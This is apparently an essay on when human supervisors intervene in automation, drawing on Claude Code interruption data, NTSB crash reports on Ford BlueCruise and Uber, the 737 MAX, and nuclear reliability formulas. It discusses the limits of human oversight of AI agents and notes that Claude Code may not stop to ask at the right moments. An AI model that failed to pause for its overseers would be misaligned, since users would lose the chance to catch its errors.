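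Many interruptions were not responses to an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people stepped in 32 percent of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent of the time because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Claude assigned these reasons, and researchers could not check the underlying conversations by hand because of privacy rules.

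The agent can also start an intervention by asking a question. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. The figures cover late 2025 and early 2026, when the longest turns nearly doubled in length in about three months, so they may already be out of date.

### When the error is out of sight

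A person balancing a stick can always see the control error, which is how far the stick leans. For a programmer supervising an agent, the error is the gap between what the agent has produced and what the programmer wants, and it may go unseen until someone reads the code or a test fails. This error may also appear all at once, or stay the same size for hours.

Threshold and accumulator models can explain control onset only once the operator is looking at the error. Until then, crossthe threshold or not, the error has no effect, and the operator gathers no evidence, however large the error becomes. Control onset therefore depends first on when the operator looks, and then on how the operator judges what they see.

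A simple calculation shows how these two steps combine. Suppose a user checks an agent's work every T minutes, an error begins at a random moment, and each check has a probability q of revealing it. The average delay before the user can intervene is

T × (1/q − 1/2).

If an operator checks every 10 minutes and has an even chance of spotting the error each time, the delay averages 15 minutes. Checking twice as often reduces it to 7.5 minutes, and making every check reliable reduces it to 5. Reaction delays of a fraction of a second, which matter so much with a falling stick, are irrelevant here.

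The time budget for intervening also differs. Programmers can undo many mistakes, so a late intervention may only waste work, but an email to a customer can't be recalled once the agent has sent it. Anthropic classified only 0.8 percent of actions by agents on its public API as irreversible. A user who watches and interrupts may have no time to stop such actions, while one who approves each action in advance can still block them.

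### Interventions missing from the records

A log of interventions leaves out every occasion when an operator should have intervened and did not. This affects estimates of timing as well as estimates of frequency. Suppose an operator has a constant hazard rate λ of acting, but the trouble clears up by itself at a rate μ, perhaps because the car ahead speeds up. Then

share of episodes with an intervention = λ/(λ + μ)

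average delay of the recorded interventions = 1/(λ + μ).

If an operator intervenes at a rate λ of 0.2 per second and episodes end for other reasons at a rate μ of 0.3 per second, the operator would take 5 seconds on average but intervenes in only 40 percent of episodes, after an average of 2 seconds. A researcher who looked only at the interventions would think this operator two and a half times as fast as they are, because slow responses are missing when the episode ends first. The calculation is the same if the episode ends in a crash that appears only in accident records.

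Wang and Zhou reduce this bias by including episodes in which nobody took over. They count the time until each episode ended, which is the right way to estimate a hazard rate if the episodes without a takeover ended for reasons unrelated to the driver's readiness to act. But nobody judged whether the driver should have taken over in those episodes, so the data don't distinguish drivers who sensibly trusted the automation from drivers who failed to notice a problem.

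Other records have different gaps. Collections of crashes and near-crashes over-represent late responses, while takeover logs over-represent people who did act, so their averages are not comparable. Anthropic's data show when users interrupted but not how many mistakes they missed. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, estimates of how often pilots fail to follow TCAS advisories ranged from 1 to 35 percent depending on the source. Voluntary reports are particularly likely to miss cases because pilots cannot report advisories they did not notice.

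The TCAS radar records avoid the worst of this problem because the transponder sends its message whatever the pilot does. But an advisory does not always mean that the pilot needed to act, and the records omit dangers that TCAS missed. Automated driving has no equivalent record of silent failures. If a driver fails to notice one and it does no harm, it appears in neither the takeover logs nor the crash records. Finding it requires measuring the error separately, for example with the second camera system that Yang and colleagues compared with the dashboards of production cars.

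## Accident investigations: intervention that came late or never

Takeover logs leave out drivers who never took over, but accident investigations can cover them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two crashes in early 2024 that involved BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system. BlueCruise steers and controls speed on mapped highways, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system fails. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles per hour, killing three people. Neither car's recorders registered any braking or steering by the driver or the system before impact.

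### How long the hazard was in view

The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m. A Honda had stopped in the centre lane of a highway with little traffic, and the Ford hit it at 75 miles per hour. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda from about 400 metres away, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Shortly before the crash, another driver approaching the Honda at an estimated 65 to 70 miles per hour had changed lanes in time.

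The second crash happened eight days later in Philadelphia, at 3:16 in the morning. A Hyundai had stopped in the left lane behind a disabled Toyota, apparently to help, and the Ford hit the Hyundai at 72 miles per hour in a work zone with a limit of 45. Both of the other drivers died. Because the road curved, the Hyundai was in view for at most 5 seconds, and possibly less, since the NTSB could not determine when a car ahead of the Ford had swerved out of the way. The driver of that car steered in time to miss the stopped vehicles but lost control and hit the barriers.

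The time budget is shorter than the time in view, because a car needs time to stop. Elsewhere in its report, the NTSB assumes braking at 1 g, the acceleration due to gravity, after 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up. On that assumption, a driver at speed v has to start braking v/(2g) + 0.2 seconds before the car would otherwise reach the obstacle. The last two columns of the table use this formula.

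| Situation | Hazard in view before impact | Latest start of braking before impact | Time budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, 75 mph | 12 s | 1.9 s | 10 s |
| Philadelphia, 71 mph | 5 s at most | 1.8 s | 3.2 s at most |
| Philadelphia at the 45 mph limit | 7.9 s at most | 1.2 s | 6.7 s at most |

Driving at the speed limit would have doubled the time budget in Philadelphia, because the Hyundai would have been in view for longer and the approaching car would have needed less time to stop.

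In both crashes, a typical driver who was watching would have had enough time to intervene. Under the threshold rule for silent cruise control failures, a driver would have braked 2.5 seconds before impact. Hard braking at that point would have stopped either car, though with little margin. The recorders would also have registered weaker or later braking, but they showed none.

The drivers could not rely on their cars to brake for them. Above 65 miles per hour, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for vehicles it has only ever detected as stationary, because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car. The owner's manual does not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was switched on in both cars but did not activate. In Philadelphia, the sensors first registered the Hyundai as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact. The detection had a confidence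 of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5.

### Where the drivers were looking

A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze. BlueCruise issues an alert when the driver has looked away from the road for 5 continuous seconds, but a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds resets the timer. A driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance back for 0.2 seconds, spending 96 percent of the time looking away from the road without setting off an alert.

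The driver in San Antonio was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. He received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact. In the last 5 seconds his gaze alternated between the screen (1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and the road (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds), starting with the screen, so he looked at the road for one second in total. (The NTSB report elsewhere gives a maximum of 0.4 seconds, but the itemised glances add up to 1.0.) The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

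The timing of the glances matters as much as their total. The driver glanced twice in the last 5 seconds before impact. The first glance lasted 0.4 seconds, from 3.6 to 3.2 seconds before impact, when he could still have stopped. The second began 1.6 seconds before impact, when even the hardest braking would only have made the collision less severe.

That may have been too little to recognise a stopped car. The NTSB cites laboratory work by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which people watched brief clips of driving scenes. When only 1 percent of the clips contained a hazard, viewers missed 57 percent of sudden, obvious hazards. A stopped car at night is less obvious, because from a distance it looks much like a moving one. The NTSB also cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared when drivers looked up from inside the car. Drivers took 2 seconds on average to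 respond after glances longer than 1.6 seconds, and 1.5 seconds after glances shorter than 1.1 seconds.

In Philadelphia, the monitoring system alerted the driver once, 26 seconds before the crash. For all of the last 5 seconds, it recorded her gaze as on the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. A photograph it took 2 seconds before impact shows her facing forward with her eyes open, holding what looks like a phone in her left hand at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position in a similar car and asked a man to look at a phone held there, the system consistently classified his gaze as on the windscreen.

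She had also been drinking. The NTSB estimates from a hospital blood test that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. Another test found cannabis, but when that sample was taken is unknown.

### Tolerance, slow evidence or no observation

A driver may fail to intervene because they see the error and tolerate it, because the evidence builds up too slowly, or because they do not see the error. Tolerance is unlikely in the San Antonio case, where the driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He had reason to protect himself, but the gaze data support his account.

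The Philadelphia crash is harder to classify. The driver may have been reading her phone, or she may have been looking past it at the road while alcohol slowed her judgement. She may also have seen the Hyundai and expected the car to brake. The NTSB cites research in which some drivers detected a hazard and still waited for the automation to respond. Investigators could not examine her phone or interview her, and the recorded data, which showed a steady speed and no braking by the driver, fit all three explanations.

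As with a programmer who has not yet read an agent's code, failure to observe lies outside the threshold and noise-driven models. To include it, let w be 1 while the operator is observing the error E and 0 otherwise. Then

threshold: act when w·E ≥ θc

noise-driven: hazard rate h = w·k·E

accumulation, without noise: dx/dt = w·E.

While w is 0, none of these operators intervenes, whatever the threshold, k or bound, so an intervention that is missing for this reason cannot be used to estimate those values. The models also do not predict when w will be 0, which depends on things like a navigation screen, a phone message or months of uneventful driving.

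The models make different predictions when observation is partial, as it was in San Antonio. During the driver's first glance, looming was between 0.28 and 0.31 per second, already above the threshold of 0.25 in the rule for silent failures. With the rule's delay of 1.5 seconds, a driver would have braked about 2.1 seconds before impact, just in time, but the real driver did nothing.

An accumulating driver fares differently. In the lower-gain model of Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, with k at 1.6, a driver who starts summing looming 5 seconds before impact and watches continuously reaches the bound of 1 with 2.7 seconds left, in time to stop. If the driver sees only what the San Antonio driver saw and remembers it perfectly between glances, the evidence is:

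after the first glance: 1.6 × ln(3.6/3.2) = 0.19

after the second glance: 0.19 + 1.6 × ln(1.6/1.2) = 0.65.

It reaches 1 only during the final glance, less than 0.2 seconds before impact. Even with the higher gain of 4.8 fitted to drivers using ordinary cruise control, it reaches 1 about 1.5 seconds before impact, too late to stop.

On these figures, an accumulation model explains this crash better than a threshold model does, but one driver is poor evidence for a general model. The calculation also ignores anything he saw more than 5 seconds before impact. A threshold model would fit too if a 0.4-second glance is too short to judge how fast an object appears to be growing, but adding that condition makes it similar to an accumulation model, because evidence must then build up over time.

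Drivers who are not looking also put a floor under the share of failures that end badly. Take the 1.3 percent risk of a late takeover that Mole and colleagues estimated for a 2-second drift, and suppose that 5 percent of drivers on a real road do not look up at all in that time. The share of late or missing takeovers rises to

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.013 = 0.062,

or about 6 percent, and four-fifths of these come from people whose threshold, noise or bound made no difference. The figure of 5 percent is invented, but even a small share of inattentive drivers can outweigh the slow tail that simulator experiments measure so carefully.

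### What the Board concluded and how Ford replied

The NTSB attributes the San Antonio crash to the driver's distraction, probably by the navigation display, due to overreliance on the automation. It lists the system's failure to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane as contributing factors. The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit, which may be why the car had stopped there.

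The Board blames the Philadelphia crash on the driver's alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, and on distraction, probably by the phone. It again cites overreliance on the automation. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's design, which let her use BlueCruise at 27 miles per hour over the limit.

In a letter to Ford of 14 April, the NTSB (2026) recommended that driver monitoring in new cars detect short distractions that add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and time its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. It also asked Ford to require automatic emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on and to limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit. In letters to federal regulators, it called for monitoring requirements, better crash recording and national guidelines for partial automation.

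Ford promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration", Shepardson reported for Reuters. Noble's *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* quotes a Ford spokesperson, who said that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures" and that alcohol was a key factor in the crashes. The claim about alcohol is true of the Ford driver in Philadelphia. In San Antonio, police found no signs of intoxication in the Ford driver, so alcohol may explain why the other car was in his path but not why he failed to respond to it.

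The absence of a defect is also limited reassurance, because a system that does not slow for stationary vehicles at highway speed can work as designed and still depend on a driver who is not watching. Noble adds that since version 1.4 BlueCruise has required emergency braking to be on, but it was already on in both crashes. Shepardson reports that Jennifer Homendy, the Board's chair, said the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version.

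### A supervisor whose job was to watch

The drivers in Texas and Pennsylvania were private motorists. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the person in the driver's seat was working as the operator of an Uber test car that was driving itself. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The operator had been working in the car for about 19 minutes. It was night, but the road was dry and lit by street lights.

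Among accounts of the investigation, Bus & Motorcoach News and Smart Cities Dive report when the system detected the pedestrian, and *Blind Spot* describes the final moments.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The system detects the pedestrian, but keeps changing its classification of her and does not predict her path |
| 1.5 s | She is partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around what it treats as a stationary object |
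| 1.2 s | The system recognises that a collision is imminent, with the car moving at 40 mph |
| 0.2 s | The system alerts the operator, who grabs the wheel |

Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking and a function that detects whether the driver is alert, but both were off while the computer was driving, leaving the operator as the only safeguard.

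According to Bus & Motorcoach News, video from inside the car shows the operator looking away from the road for an extended period, towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video.

If the pedestrian was visible to a person for as long as she was to the sensors, the operator had about 4.5 seconds to start braking, under the same braking assumption as before. At 40 miles per hour, hard braking has to start 1.1 seconds before impact to stop the car, and the alert came almost a second after that. The shortest average takeover time in the review by Liang and colleagues is 0.69 seconds, more than three times the warning the operator received. An operator relying on the alert could not have prevented the collision, however quickly she reacted.

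The operator in Tempe did take control of the wheel. Her reaction was extremely fast if measured from the alert, but more than 5 seconds late if measured from the first detection. Neither figure describes how she decided to act, because for nearly all of that time there is no sign that she had seen a hazard.

Her training and duties did not prevent this. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each test car from two to one, Fortune reports. A second operator helps only when the two do not look away at the same time. If each looks away 10 percent of the time, independently of the other, nobody is watching 1 percent of the time. The benefit is smaller if each relaxes because the other is there.

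### Crews facing several alarms at once

The pilots in both Boeing 737 MAX accidents had plenty of signals that something was wrong. One aircraft crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 and the other near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019. In both, a flight-control program called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a pilot command, activated when it should not have.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) deals with the design of the aircraft. Boeing's hazard assessments relied on assumptions about how pilots would recognise and respond to unintended MCAS operation, and the crews' responses did not match them. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, allowed such assumptions but, as the NTSB notes, gave no clear direction on how to account for several alerts and indications appearing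 together, as they did for these crews. In AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, Robert Sumwalt, then the Board's chairman, describes pilots dealing with "multiple alarms and alerts at the same time".

The human response is an assumption in this kind of assessment. If it is assumed to be quick and correct, the calculation omits the very slow responses and failures to intervene that occur in every study of human timing. The TCAS radar records show the same gap between assumed and actual responses.

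The three explanations are difficult to apply to these crews. Failure to observe and tolerance both seem unlikely when several alarms are going off. Slow accumulation is more plausible. Evidence that something was wrong must have built up quickly, but evidence for one particular fault may have built up slowly, because each alarm could indicate a different one. Representing this requires a model with a separate bound for each possible response, in which alarms that support different responses delay them all. In the stick experiments of Suzuki and colleagues, choosing between left and right added only about 0.07 seconds, but choosing between explanations for an aircraft's abnormal behavior must take far longer.

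This remains a hypothesis. AVweb notes that the 2019 report does not analyse the accident pilots' actions, so it cannot establish whether they responded late, in a way Boeing had not expected, or both.

The Board made seven recommendations to the FAA. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), they include better tools for checking assumptions about how pilots handle dangerous failures, and changes to cockpit alerts, procedures or training where pilots might not act as the manufacturer assumed.

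### From single cases to rates

One well-documented case can prove that a failure mode exists, however many successful takeovers appear in other records. The San Antonio crash shows that a driver can fail to notice a stopped car on a straight, lit road while a gaze monitor rates him attentive. In the Tempe crash, a person whose job was to watch stopped watching within 20 minutes.

Accident investigations cannot establish how often operators fail to intervene in time, because investigators choose cases for their outcome. Calculating the rate requires counting both the failures and the occasions on which an operator had to act, and both counts are uncertain for partial automation.

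Even the count of crashes is incomplete. US regulators require carmakers to report serious crashes involving partial automation, but a company can only report those it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB asked about it. By the end of 2025, Ford had filed 35 reports and Tesla 2,439. Tesla found 83 percent of its cases through data its cars transmit, whereas Ford's data programs do not transmit whether an airbag deployed. The gap between the companies may therefore reflect how they detect crashes more than how their drivers behave.

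The number of occasions when the driver had to act is harder still to obtain. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that Ford told regulators of nine crashes with BlueCruise in hands-free mode and cited more than half a billion miles under the system's control, or roughly one known crash per 55 million miles. By autumn 2026 the total had reached a billion hands-free miles, Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. But in most of those miles the driver had nothing to correct, so the mileage doesn't show how often drivers failed when they had to act. Nine crashes would mean that drivers failed half the time if they had to act in 18 situations, but only once in a thousand if they had to act in 9,000.

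Ford's own research produced some rates, though for narrower questions. Jacobs describes an early trial in which Ford used General Motors' Super Cruise for comparison. When the system disengaged, 80 percent of participants missed critical warning cues. Ford says it redesigned its displays and alerts before launch in response to such findings. Warnings are easier to notice than silent failures, but a display that confuses people in a trial may become clearer with use.

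## Applying the evidence to the design of supervised automation

Before the aircraft entered service, Boeing had to assume how pilots would respond to an MCAS fault. Every designer of supervised automation makes a similar assumption, and two models can predict the same response time for the average operator but differ greatly in how often they predict operators will act too late.

Suppose tests with a falling stick give an average action point of 0.10 radians (5.7 degrees), and operators cannot recover the stick beyond 0.20. If they have a threshold with normally distributed scatter and a standard deviation of 0.02, the limit lies five standard deviations above the average. About 3 control onsets in 10 million then come too late. If the action points instead follow an exponential distribution with the same average, the share of late onsets is

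exp(−0.20/0.10) = 0.135,

or 13.5 percent.

The comparison is a little unfair because the exponential distribution also has five times the spread, which anyone who measured it would notice. In the next table, each distribution therefore has a mean and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the limit moves out to 0.50.

| Distribution of action points | Share beyond 0.50 |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.003% |
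| Exponential | 0.7% |
| Lognormal | 0.9% |

Designers who work from a mean and a standard deviation often assume a normal curve, which is unrealistic here because it puts 16 percent of action points below zero. The lognormal row describes an operator with a fixed threshold and a variable delay, who is late slightly more often than the noise-driven operator in the exponential row. The shape of the tail therefore matters more to a designer than which family of models is right.

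Tests alone rarely include enough trials to measure how often operators intervene very late. If 100 trials produce no late onset, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials with no late onset. Designers therefore have to extrapolate from a model, as nuclear engineers have done for decades.

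### Time needed and time available

*Human reliability analysis* estimates the chance that people will fail to do what a safety plan requires of them. One method, HCR/ORE, grew out of experiments in which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, timed control-room crews in simulators. A 2006 review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices*, sets out its formula:

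P(no response in time) = 1 − Φ[ln(Tw/T½)/σ].

Tw is the time available for working out what to do, T½ is the median response time, σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of response time, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes response times are lognormal.

Suppose response times are lognormal, with a median of 2 seconds, and the operator has 5 seconds to respond. If the standard deviation of log response time, σ, is 0.5, the limit lies 1.83 standard deviations above the median on the log scale (ln(5/2) = 0.916), and 3.3 percent of responses come too late. If σ is 0.8, 12.6 percent come too late.

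| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Late responses with 5 s available | 3.3% | 12.6% |
| Late responses with 10 s available | 0.06% | 2.2% |
| Time needed for 1 late response in 1,000 | 9.4 s | 24 s |

With σ at 0.5, 95 percent of operators respond within 4.6 seconds. A designer who checks only this conservative figure against the 5 seconds available will approve the design, even though some operators may take longer than 5 seconds. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability from the Convolution* (2024) warns that such point estimates can mask the risk from variation among crews.

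Both values of σ are plausible. Liang and colleagues tabulate drivers' response times to takeover requests in 28 experimental conditions. If those times were lognormal, their means and standard deviations give a σ between about 0.26 and 0.56. Control-room crews can vary more. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, reports that the lognormal generally fits crews' times better than other distributions, and that the 95th percentile in the EPRI data can reach six times the median. That ratio corresponds to a σ of about 1.1, at which 20 percent of responses would be late in the 5-second example.

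The formula summarizes response times but does not explain them. An earlier version adjusted the curve for training, experience, stress and the quality of the controls, but EPRI's experiments did not support those adjustments and they were dropped. The NRC also objects that the method in effect assumes crews will always diagnose the problem correctly if they have enough time. Extending the curve to long periods can therefore produce estimates that are far too optimistic.

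The NRC's own method, IDHEAS-ECA, deals with this by calculating two probabilities. Pt is the chance that the time needed exceeds the time available. Pc is the chance of failure even with enough time, because people do not detect the problem, misunderstand it, decide wrongly, carry out the action badly or fail to coordinate with another team. The NRC combines them as

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt).

If 2 percent of operators never notice the failure and everything else goes well, the total probability of not intervening in time for the 5-second case with σ at 0.5 is 1 − 0.98 × 0.967, or 5.3 percent. Doubling the time available reduces it to 2.1 percent. Adding more time barely lowers it further, because nearly all the remaining misses come from operators who never notice the failure.

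Even well-trained crews miss obvious signals. Chang describes a simulator exercise in which 14 crews had to notice that a cooling pump had stopped. The alarm panel had been dark until then, and the analysts could foresee no reason the alarm would be hard to detect, but one crew still missed it. A single miss among 14 crews is too little data to estimate a rate. In the wider collection of simulator records, crews who failed to detect a signal had mostly been relying on their own awareness, without a procedure that required them to look. Someone supervising a car for silent failures always has to rely on their own awareness in the same way.

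Three details of the nuclear method matter for other kinds of automation. First, the time needed includes the whole recovery, not just its start. If a driver needs 1.5 of the 5 seconds to brake, only 3.5 remain for control onset, and the share of late responses rises from 3.3 to 13 percent. Second, the time available is uncertain, and the NRC warns that using a single value for it makes Pt too low. If 5 seconds is the median, with a log standard deviation of 0.3, the share of late responses rises from 3.3 to 5.8 percent. Third, the lowest error rates in the method assume a team whose members check one another's work, so they are too low for someone supervising alone.

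The arithmetic used for nuclear tasks also applies to a car, but the numbers do not transfer directly because most nuclear tasks take minutes or hours. The NRC has applied the same arithmetic to a confined-space scenario in which people have only 60 seconds.

### Warning earlier

In the 5-second example, giving the warning two seconds earlier reduces late responses from 3.3 to 0.6 percent when σ is 0.5, and from 12.6 to 5.9 percent when σ is 0.8. Operators whose response times have a long slow tail need more than two extra seconds.

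How much warning drivers need is less settled than published recommendations suggest. Experiments commonly use a time budget of 7 seconds, but Liang and colleagues cite one study in which drivers given 7 seconds understood the situation poorly, and another in which the researchers doubted that 7 seconds would be enough for most drivers on real roads. Recommendations in the 11 studies they tabulate range from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of those studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the recommendations partly reflect the budgets researchers chose to test. In the study that tested the widest range, from 3 to 60 seconds, the recommended budget was 10 seconds.

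Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes first improve as the time budget grows and then decline. The case for a decline is weaker for safety alone, because their measure of outcome also includes comfort and efficiency. They expect safety to level off at a high value. The main safety argument against long budgets is that drivers may assume an early request is a false alarm and ignore it.

A more sensitive alarm is not worth the extra false alarms in a fast process, but it may be in a slow one. Suppose an alarm checks a measurement whose normal fluctuations follow a bell curve. Lowering the alarm limit from four standard deviations to three makes a false alarm about 43 times as likely at each check. If the error grows exponentially with time constant τ, the lower limit makes the warning earlier by τ·ln(4/3), or about 0.29τ. That is less than a tenth of a second on the fast stick, but almost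 three minutes in a plant where τ is ten minutes.

Operators also learn how often an alarm is right. If the automation needs intervention once in 1,000 hours and the alarm sounds falsely once in 100 hours, ten alarms out of eleven are false. It is then sensible for an operator to wait for confirmation, but in an accumulation model this corresponds to a higher bound, which delays the response to the one real alarm. TCAS advisories may have this problem, since roughly half of those in the American analysis cited by Londner and Moss came when the aircraft were already safely separated.

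*Adaptive time budgets* are meant to avoid warnings that come too early for some drivers and too late for others. The car predicts how long this driver will take to respond in this situation and adds a buffer. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment with buffers of 3 to 6 seconds, in which 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the chosen rate. The buffer has to allow time for the manoeuvre and for errors in the prediction. If the car correctly predicts a median of 2 seconds and adds 4, then 1.4 percent of drivers with a σ of 0.5 will still not have started after 6 seconds, and 8.5 percent of those with a σ of 0.8.

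All these schemes require the automation to know that it is about to fail. In a silent failure, it does not.

### Making the error easier to see

If operators accumulate evidence, making the evidence clearer helps more than increasing the available time by the same proportion. In one example, the drift-diffusion operator has a bound of 1, noise of 0.5 and a drift of 1 per second, and the evidence has 2 seconds to reach the bound.

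| Design | Late responses |
|---|---|
| Original | 4.6% |
| Twice as much time | 0.05% |
| Evidence twice as strong | 0.0004% |

Stronger evidence has such a large effect because it makes the operator both faster and more consistent. These figures leave out movement time and the chance that the operator is not looking, so a real display could not come close to the values in the last row.

An operator who already sees the error but tolerates it would gain nothing from a clearer display. More information also does not always shorten the tail. When Zgonnikov and Lubashevsky let people see the sideways movement of the stick's tip as well as its angle, the tail of the distribution of action points seemed to get heavier. A designer therefore has to test how a new display affects late responses, because the average might improve while the tail gets worse.

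Warnings that use more than one sense have better support. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' table, drivers watching a video took over after an average of 2.42 seconds when the request was only visual and 1.88 seconds when it also included vibration. Adding sound to both did not shorten the average further (1.95 seconds). The standard deviations were around a second, however, and the slowest drivers may not have improved by as much as the average, which fell by about half a second.

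Another option is to tell the operator when to look. Chang's finding about self-awareness suggests that scheduled checks could catch failures people would otherwise miss. Such checks suit a plant or software agent, where errors develop over minutes, much better than a car, which can leave its lane within seconds.

### Monitoring attention

Attention monitoring helps with operators who would otherwise never notice. In the earlier example with 10 seconds available, 2.1 percent of operators fail, almost all because they did not notice. A monitor that brought half of those operators back to the task in time would cut the failure rate to about 1.1 percent. With 5 seconds available, the same monitor would reduce the rate only from 5.3 to 4.3 percent, because most of those failures come from slow responses.

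The benefit depends on whether the monitor measures attention or only something related to it. The systems in both BlueCruise crashes classified the drivers as attentive, and the NTSB based its recommendations on this. Liang and colleagues are inconsistent about how mature the technology is. In their text, they describe visual attention as a validated predictor of takeover time that is ready for use, but in their table they classify it as "emerging" and note that poor lighting or an obstructed camera can defeat it. In both places they call gaze a strong predictor. More evidence supports steering and pedal sensors, but these detect only physical readiness, not whether the driver understands the situation.

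Heart-rate sensors and similar devices might detect driver states that a camera cannot, though they are sensitive to movement and other interference. Liang and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of measurement to reduce false detections. No combination will identify a driver who watches the road carefully and sees the hazard but expects the car to deal with it.

### Slowing the process

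The models disagree about much else, but they all predict that slowing the growth of the error helps. For an exponentially growing error and a noise-driven operator whose hazard rate h depends only on the size of the error, the chance of still waiting at the limit is

exp[−∫h dt] = exp[−τ∫(h/θ) dθ],

where the second integral runs from the starting error to the limit. Doubling τ doubles the exponent, which squares the probability. A 13.5 percent chance of acting too late becomes 1.8 percent, and a 1 percent chance becomes 0.01 percent. This holds however the hazard depends on the error, even if it is constant.

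For an operator with a threshold θc and a delay, the time between reaching the threshold and reaching the limit is τ·ln(θmax/θc), so doubling τ doubles the longest delay that keeps the error within the limit. An accumulating operator acts after the error has grown by b/τ, so doubling τ halves that growth. A designer can therefore be confident that increasing τ helps, even without knowing which model is right.

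People may lose some of the benefit by waiting longer to intervene, though. The drivers in Mole and colleagues' lane-drift experiment spent almost two-thirds of any extra time waiting. A slower car also delays its passengers and perhaps the traffic behind it. It may be enough to slow down only when the automation is uncertain.

With software agents, a designer can delay when actions take effect without slowing the agent's work. For example, an agent might hold each outgoing email for five minutes. If the user checks every ten minutes, at moments unrelated to the email, and notices half of the mistakes at each check, the user will catch a quarter of the bad emails before they are sent. A ten-minute hold guarantees one check, so the user catches half. With each additional check, the user catches half of the bad emails that remain.

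### A fallback that needs no human

The automation can also put itself into a safe state if nobody responds. If 5.3 percent of operators act too late and an independent fallback fails one time in ten, both fail 0.53 percent of the time. Even a mediocre fallback can therefore achieve as much as a tenfold reduction in late responses.

Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. In the Philadelphia crash, the sensors did not register the stopped car with enough confidence for emergency braking either, so the fallback was likely to fail when it was needed. The NRC is similarly strict about human recovery from error, stating that "there are no truly independent opportunities to correct the errors". An analyst may count on a recovery only if there is a way to recover from the failure, a cue that reveals it, someone responsible for watching for that cue,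 and enough time left to act.

The NRC's criteria also apply to a person who supervises automation. A driver facing a silent failure has a working brake and is responsible for watching, but the cue may be weak or absent, and the time to respond may be too short. Under these criteria, a designer should not count on the driver at all in that situation.

A fallback also changes the operator's behaviour. In the looming-prediction model of Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, a driver who expects the car to brake accumulates evidence more slowly. But even if a fallback tripled the share of late responses, from 5 to 15 percent, the overall failure rate would be only 1.5 percent if the fallback worked nine times out of ten, independently of whether the driver was late. Without a fallback, it would be 5 percent. The fallback makes things worse only if drivers rely on it in situations it cannot handle,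 which they may do if nobody tells them what those situations are.

### What a robot learns from silence

*AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which people step in when a robot behaves unsafely or poorly, and the robot learns from the correction. A robot that learns this way also has to interpret the much longer periods when nobody intervenes, which requires an assumption about control onset.

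The simplest assumption is that a supervisor who does not intervene approves of the robot's behaviour. This would be correct if the supervisor had a fixed threshold for intervening, no delay and constant attention, because any error larger than the threshold would trigger an intervention at once.

The supervisor's reaction delay alone makes a robot too tolerant of error if the robot counts everything before a takeover as approved. If the error grows exponentially with time constant τ and the supervisor takes over τ after it crosses their threshold, the error has by then reached 2.7 times the threshold, and the robot learns to tolerate errors that large. Discarding the last moments before each takeover would help, but the right amount to discard depends on how much the delay varies.

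Methods that treat intervention as probabilistic give less weight to a lack of intervention. Suppose the robot's behaviour is equally likely to be good or bad, and a supervisor who is watching intervenes in bad behaviour at a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per second. After 3 seconds without intervention, the chance that the behaviour is bad has fallen only to 43 percent. After 30 seconds it is about 5 percent. If there is also an even chance that the supervisor was not watching during those 30 seconds, the chance that the behaviour is bad is still 34 percent.

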